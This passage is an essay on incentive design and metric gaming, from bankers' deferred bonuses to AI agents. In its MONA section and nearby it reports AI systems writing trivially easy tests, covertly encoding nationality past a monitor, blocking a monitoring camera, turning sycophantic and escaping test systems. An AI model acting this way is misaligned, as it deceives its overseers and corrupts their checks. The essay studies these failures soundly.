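Evidence about an agent's past choices accumulates, so a later payment can reward the right choice more accurately. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) weighs this gain against the cost of making an impatient agent wait. The agent acts once, in private, and signals about the action arrive over the following years. If the agent doesn't mind risk and has no money to pay back, the best contract pays only for the most favourable record possible. The paper's 2019 version shows that such a contract needs at most two payment dates.

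Suppose careful work costs the software contractor an extra $10,000. Each year, the code has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure if the contractor was careful and a 15 percent chance if not. The company promises a bonus if the code runs for t years without such a failure. The contractor is more impatient than the company, so each year of waiting raises the cost of a given incentive by 10 percent. In today's money, the bonus that just persuades the contractor to take care has an expected cost to the company of

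$10,000 × 1.1ᵗ / (1 − (0.85/0.95)ᵗ)

The denominator grows because a longer clean record is better evidence of care, while the factor 1.1ᵗ compensates the contractor for waiting. The cost is $104,500 if the company pays after one year, $36,000 after seven and $51,500 after fifteen. A seven-year delay costs the least, though paying after five years costs only about $1,700 more.

Much of the evidence on deferral comes from banks, where a regulator, not the principal, imposes the delay. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, British rules made banks hold back part of the bonuses of staff who take large risks. The banks had to be able to cancel or reclaim the money if losses or misconduct came to light. In 2016 the regulators raised the minimum delay for some senior staff from three years to five or seven. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) compares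 these staff with colleagues at the same six banks whose minimum had not changed. The affected group's total pay rose more, which is consistent with banks compensating them for the wait. Banks had been deferring a slightly larger share of some bonuses than the rules required, and this extra share nearly halved for the affected group. The researchers couldn't check whether the affected staff had also been promoted that year.

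In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2021), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp explain why rules that delay or claw back bankers' bonuses may fail. Shareholders decide how the bank pays its staff, and if they expect the government to rescue a failing bank, they may want the staff to take excessive risks. If a rule controls when bonuses are paid, shareholders can still change the size of the bonus or the salary. In the model, moderate deferral reliably reduces risk only when bankers have good offers elsewhere, and very long deferral always increases it. The economists would rather make shareholders put up more of the bank's capital, so that they lose more when it fails.

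That objection is much weaker when the principal wants the long-term outcome, because it then has no reason to undo its own deferral. There is little evidence on the rules themselves. Sakalauskaite and Harris cite a study by Kleymenova and Tuna, which found that British banks contributed less to risk in the financial system after the first pay code, but the code combined several rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) says there is no empirical evidence that pay restrictions are either necessary or sufficient to curb bank risk. Britain has since shortened the delay. A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform* says a single four-year minimum deferral took effect in October 2025. The minimum for the most senior managers had been seven years, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses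 for 2025*.

Another weakness of reclaiming pay is that the contract has to state what triggers it. Many companies let their boards take back executives' pay if the accounts turn out to be wrong. Chan, Chen and colleagues, in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, found that some of these companies manipulated their accounts less and their real transactions more, which leaves the accounts accurate. The study also found that this raised profits and share performance for a while, but the trend reversed after three years.

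An AI agent has no savings to forfeit. If it handles one request and remembers nothing afterwards, it also can't receive a delayed reward. Su's long-lived assistants could lose computing budget or permissions when old work turned out badly, but this would only influence an assistant whose behaviour depends on its future. A developer could use the late result in training, but by then would probably have replaced the system that did the work.

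The developer, however, does have wealth and tenure. A customer could hold back part of the developer's fee until the software had run for several years, which would give the developer a reason to care about maintenance when training and testing the agent. This is the easiest form of deferral to apply to AI, but the developer still needs an early sign of good maintenance.

### Waiting before the next step

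A principal can also postpone its next decision until more results arrive. For example, an AI developer might wait 90 days after releasing one system before using it to help build the next.

A wait of this length can expose faults that appear within weeks of heavy use, but it helps little with outcomes that take years. The developer that ran 20 rounds of selection before a five-year outcome arrived would still run about 10 if it added 90 days to each round.

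Waiting also means going without whatever the next system would have contributed in the meantime. A developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is an argument for requiring the wait by law. In medicine, the loss from waiting can be very large, if the estimate of the life-years lost to missing research on early-stage cancers is even roughly right.

### Paying on a forecast

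The principal can ask forecasters to predict the outcome and pay the agent based on their forecasts instead of waiting. The surrogate index also predicts the outcome, but with a fixed formula. Forecasters can consider other evidence. For example, if the agent is a software contractor, they can read the code, talk to the people who use it and notice that the contractor has stopped writing documentation.

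The forecasters need a reason to be honest. Suppose one of them thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the software will still work well in five years. She will pay a penalty of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.7 gives her an expected penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.25. If following every project for five years costs too much, the company can follow a random tenth of them and multiply the penalties by ten.

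AI could make such forecasts cheap enough for ordinary use. Public forecasting contests give some indication of AI forecasters' accuracy, but most contest questions are settled within months. A good record on those questions is only weak evidence of accuracy five or ten years ahead, where forecasters have few past cases to learn from.

Agents can game a forecast too. A share price is a forecast of a firm's later profits, made by people who lose money when they are wrong, and in Stein's model managers still sacrifice later value to raise it. If the contractor can freely consult an AI forecaster, it could also test 30 versions of the same work and hand in the one with the highest forecast, which would partly select for the forecaster's mistakes. The company can make this harder by keeping the forecaster private and gathering some of the evidence itself.

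Forecasting fails when nobody can ever measure the outcome, because the principal has nothing to score the forecasts against. The forecasters' best strategy is then to predict what the principal wants to hear.

### Hiding the weights or the test

An agent who doesn't know what will count is less able to concentrate on it. Jeremy Bentham made this argument for civil service examinations in 1830, as Bevan and Hood did for English hospitals. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer work out when it holds. In their model, the agent has two tasks and knows which is easier, while the principal doesn't know and wants a balance of both.

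Suppose the contractor can do 10 units of work and finds features slightly easier than maintenance. The company announces that it will toss a coin at the end of the year to decide whether to pay 3 for each feature and 1 for each unit of maintenance, or the reverse. Ten features would earn 30 or 10, while five units of each would earn 20 either way. The average is the same, so a contractor who dislikes risk will split the work evenly.

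The drawback of secrecy is that it exposes the contractor to more risk. Ederer and colleagues show that an announced scheme is better if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, isn't very risk-averse, or works for a principal who doesn't much need effort to be balanced across tasks. Secrecy is better when, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task, because a little uncertainty is then enough to even out the work.

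Edward Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) gives another reason to announce what will be tested. Suppose a syllabus has ten topics, a test covers two of them, and a pupil earns a reward of 10 for each tested topic they know. A pupil who knows which two will appear gains 10 from learning each of them and nothing from learning the rest. A pupil who doesn't know can expect a gain of 2 on average from learning any topic. If the effort of learning a topic is equivalent to 1 unit of reward, the pupil will learn all ten topics when the test is secret and only two when it is announced. If the effort is equivalent to 3, the pupil will learn nothing for the secret test and two topics for the announced one. Secrecy is therefore better when pupils learn easily or rewards are large, and announcing the test is better when people would otherwise give up.

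The coin toss doesn't transfer to AI, because training that maximises average reward makes a certain 20 worth the same as an even chance of 30 or 10. The agent would do whatever was easier. The developer can build risk aversion into the score, for instance by rewarding the square root of the total. Putting all effort into features would then average 4.32, while splitting it evenly would earn 4.47. Like the coin toss, this works only if the developer can measure both tasks, so neither method helps with maintenance that nobody can see.

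Keeping the questions secret does transfer, because an agent can't memorise answers it has never seen. But keeping the requirements secret can make a test reject correct solutions, as happened when hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified required a function name that the description never mentioned. A secret test also becomes less useful over time, because developers learn a little about it from each published score.

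### Using judgement alongside the numbers

A good programmer can often tell whether code is well maintained long before it fails, even though no court could verify the opinion. The company can therefore promise an extra bonus based on its own judgement, but the contractor has to trust it to pay. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) finds that a company keeps such a promise only if the relationship is worth more to it than the bonus money it would save by breaking the promise.

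In the earlier comparison, a feature was worth 1 and a unit of maintenance 3. Ideal pay produced a surplus of 5 a year, the ticket count alone 4, and the feature count alone 0.5. Suppose the company keeps the whole surplus, pays 1 per ticket by contract, and promises another 2 for each unit of maintenance it judges good, so that it owes 6 for the ideal 3 units. If it refuses to pay, the contractor never trusts it again, and its surplus falls from 5 to 4 a year from then on. The company will therefore keep its promise only if the interest rate is below 17 percent.

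If the company had only the feature count to fall back on, it would owe 9 and lose 4.5 a year by breaking its promise, so it would keep the promise at any rate below 50 percent. A better metric can therefore make the company's judgement less trustworthy, because the company loses less by cheating.

Judges also make mistakes and have favourites. The maintainers in METR's study would have merged only 68 percent of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted. Employers of fund managers promoted women less often than men with similar records. Agents also learn to please the judge. At the Air Force Academy, the calculus professor who ranked last by students' marks in later courses ranked sixth in student evaluations.

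An AI agent doesn't need to trust a promise, so the problem that Baker, Gibbons and Murphy analysed largely disappears. Pleasing the judge becomes a bigger problem, because training on human ratings selects directly for whatever raters like. One result is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

### Approving each step before its results

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it. If rᵢ is the reward at step i, training favours actions that raise

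rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ is the discount on later rewards. An early action can therefore pay off by making a later score easier to obtain. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that drops every later term and replaces them with an approval, so that the agent maximises only

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

In "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without looking at the action's results.

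In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests and then poor code that passed them. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had kept back. Both versions received the same rewards at each step and differed only in how far into the future training counted rewards.

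A second experiment asked the model to summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, and then to decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for applicants of some nationalities, and the monitor did not detect this. The model also did this in a run where the researchers had accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality, so it probably did not learn to hide the information because of the monitor. The model trained with MONA made decisions about as accurate as possible without using nationality.

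In the third, a simulated robot could earn a second reward by pushing a box in front of the camera monitoring it. The MONA agent pushed one box into the hole, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

The principal has to approve each step by judging in advance how it will turn out, because basing approval on how it did turn out brings the problem back. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed second model made from the first model's summaries, the first model again learned to covertly include nationality in the summaries.

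MONA doesn't stop an agent from misleading the overseer in a single step, so it can't prevent sycophancy. The same problem appears in Prat's human advisers, who recommended whatever looked clever to a client who saw only the advice. MONA also keeps an agent from learning good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move that experts first took for a blunder, and an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would improve monitoring first.

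### Weaker bonuses, separate jobs and fewer temptations

If no one can measure or judge the neglected work, the principal can still reduce the incentive to neglect it. The simplest way is to weaken the bonus or, in the extreme, pay a fixed wage, as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder. The European cap on bankers' bonuses gives some idea of what happens in practice. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that when a banker's bonus came close to the limit of twice fixed pay, fixed pay grew about 5 percent more the next year than it did for similar colleagues, and growth in total pay didn't clearly slow. The bank can't reclaim fixed pay, so these bankers had less at stake in the long term. Sakalauskaite and Harris also mention research that found affected banks performed worse when the cap arrived in 2014, possibly because staff made less effort.

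Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work differently. In their model of two identical workers and many small tasks, the best arrangement gives all the hardest-to-measure tasks to one worker and the rest to the other. The company could hire one contractor to build features for a large bonus and another to do maintenance for a flat fee. The first would have no maintenance to neglect, but could still build features that are hard to maintain. Some qualities, such as the speed and care that go into a single piece of work, can't be divided between workers.

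A principal can also forbid competing activities. Suppose an hour of the contractor's time is worth 10 to the company, and t hours on a private project bring the contractor 20√t. The contractor works on the project until another hour of it earns no more than the company's bonus rate:

| Company's bonus rate per hour | Hours on the private project | Value to the contractor | Value the company loses |
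|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 250 |

The company should allow the project if its bonus rate is above 5 and forbid it if the rate is lower. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that strict rules make sense alongside weak bonuses, and they explain much of bureaucracy this way. When results are hard to measure, the bonus has to be weak, so the employer forbids things it would let a well-paid salesperson do.

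Both ideas apply to AI agents. Copies of an agent cost little, so a company can easily assign features and maintenance to different ones. But this separation may not prevent gaming, because in the MONA experiment with the fixed second model, one agent learned to exploit another that had no part in the scheme. Restricting an agent's tasks means limiting its permissions, and by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, it should have wide permissions only where its principal can check the results well. Employees mostly obey such rules, but agents in security tests have broken out of their test systems, so the limits have to be technical.

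A developer can weaken the bonus by training less hard on the score. The agent then keeps more of its existing habits, which helps only if those habits are good.

### Instilling the purpose

The remaining remedy is to make the agent want the final outcome. In Wang and Huang's model, this means lowering λ, the degree to which the score drives behaviour. In the earlier example with ten equally valuable qualities and a score that covered one, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.5 cut the loss from 42.5 to 3.5 percent without any new measurement. Employers do something similar when they hire people who take pride in their work, but a developer can go further because it can change the agent itself.

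However, long training on scores might wear away a purpose that the developer instilled earlier, since later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model with a character of its own may game its rewards in ways its training never directly encouraged.

It is also hard to tell whether the training has worked. Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of honest bug reports, hoping to make it honest about everything. A test made of more bug reports could show that the agent reports bugs honestly, but not that it would admit to skipping the maintenance. A test of whether an agent has taken on a purpose is itself an interim metric, and training on it can make it unreliable, as with any other metric. The developer therefore has to test the agent in situations unlike those used in training, and find new ones whenever it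 trains on the old ones.
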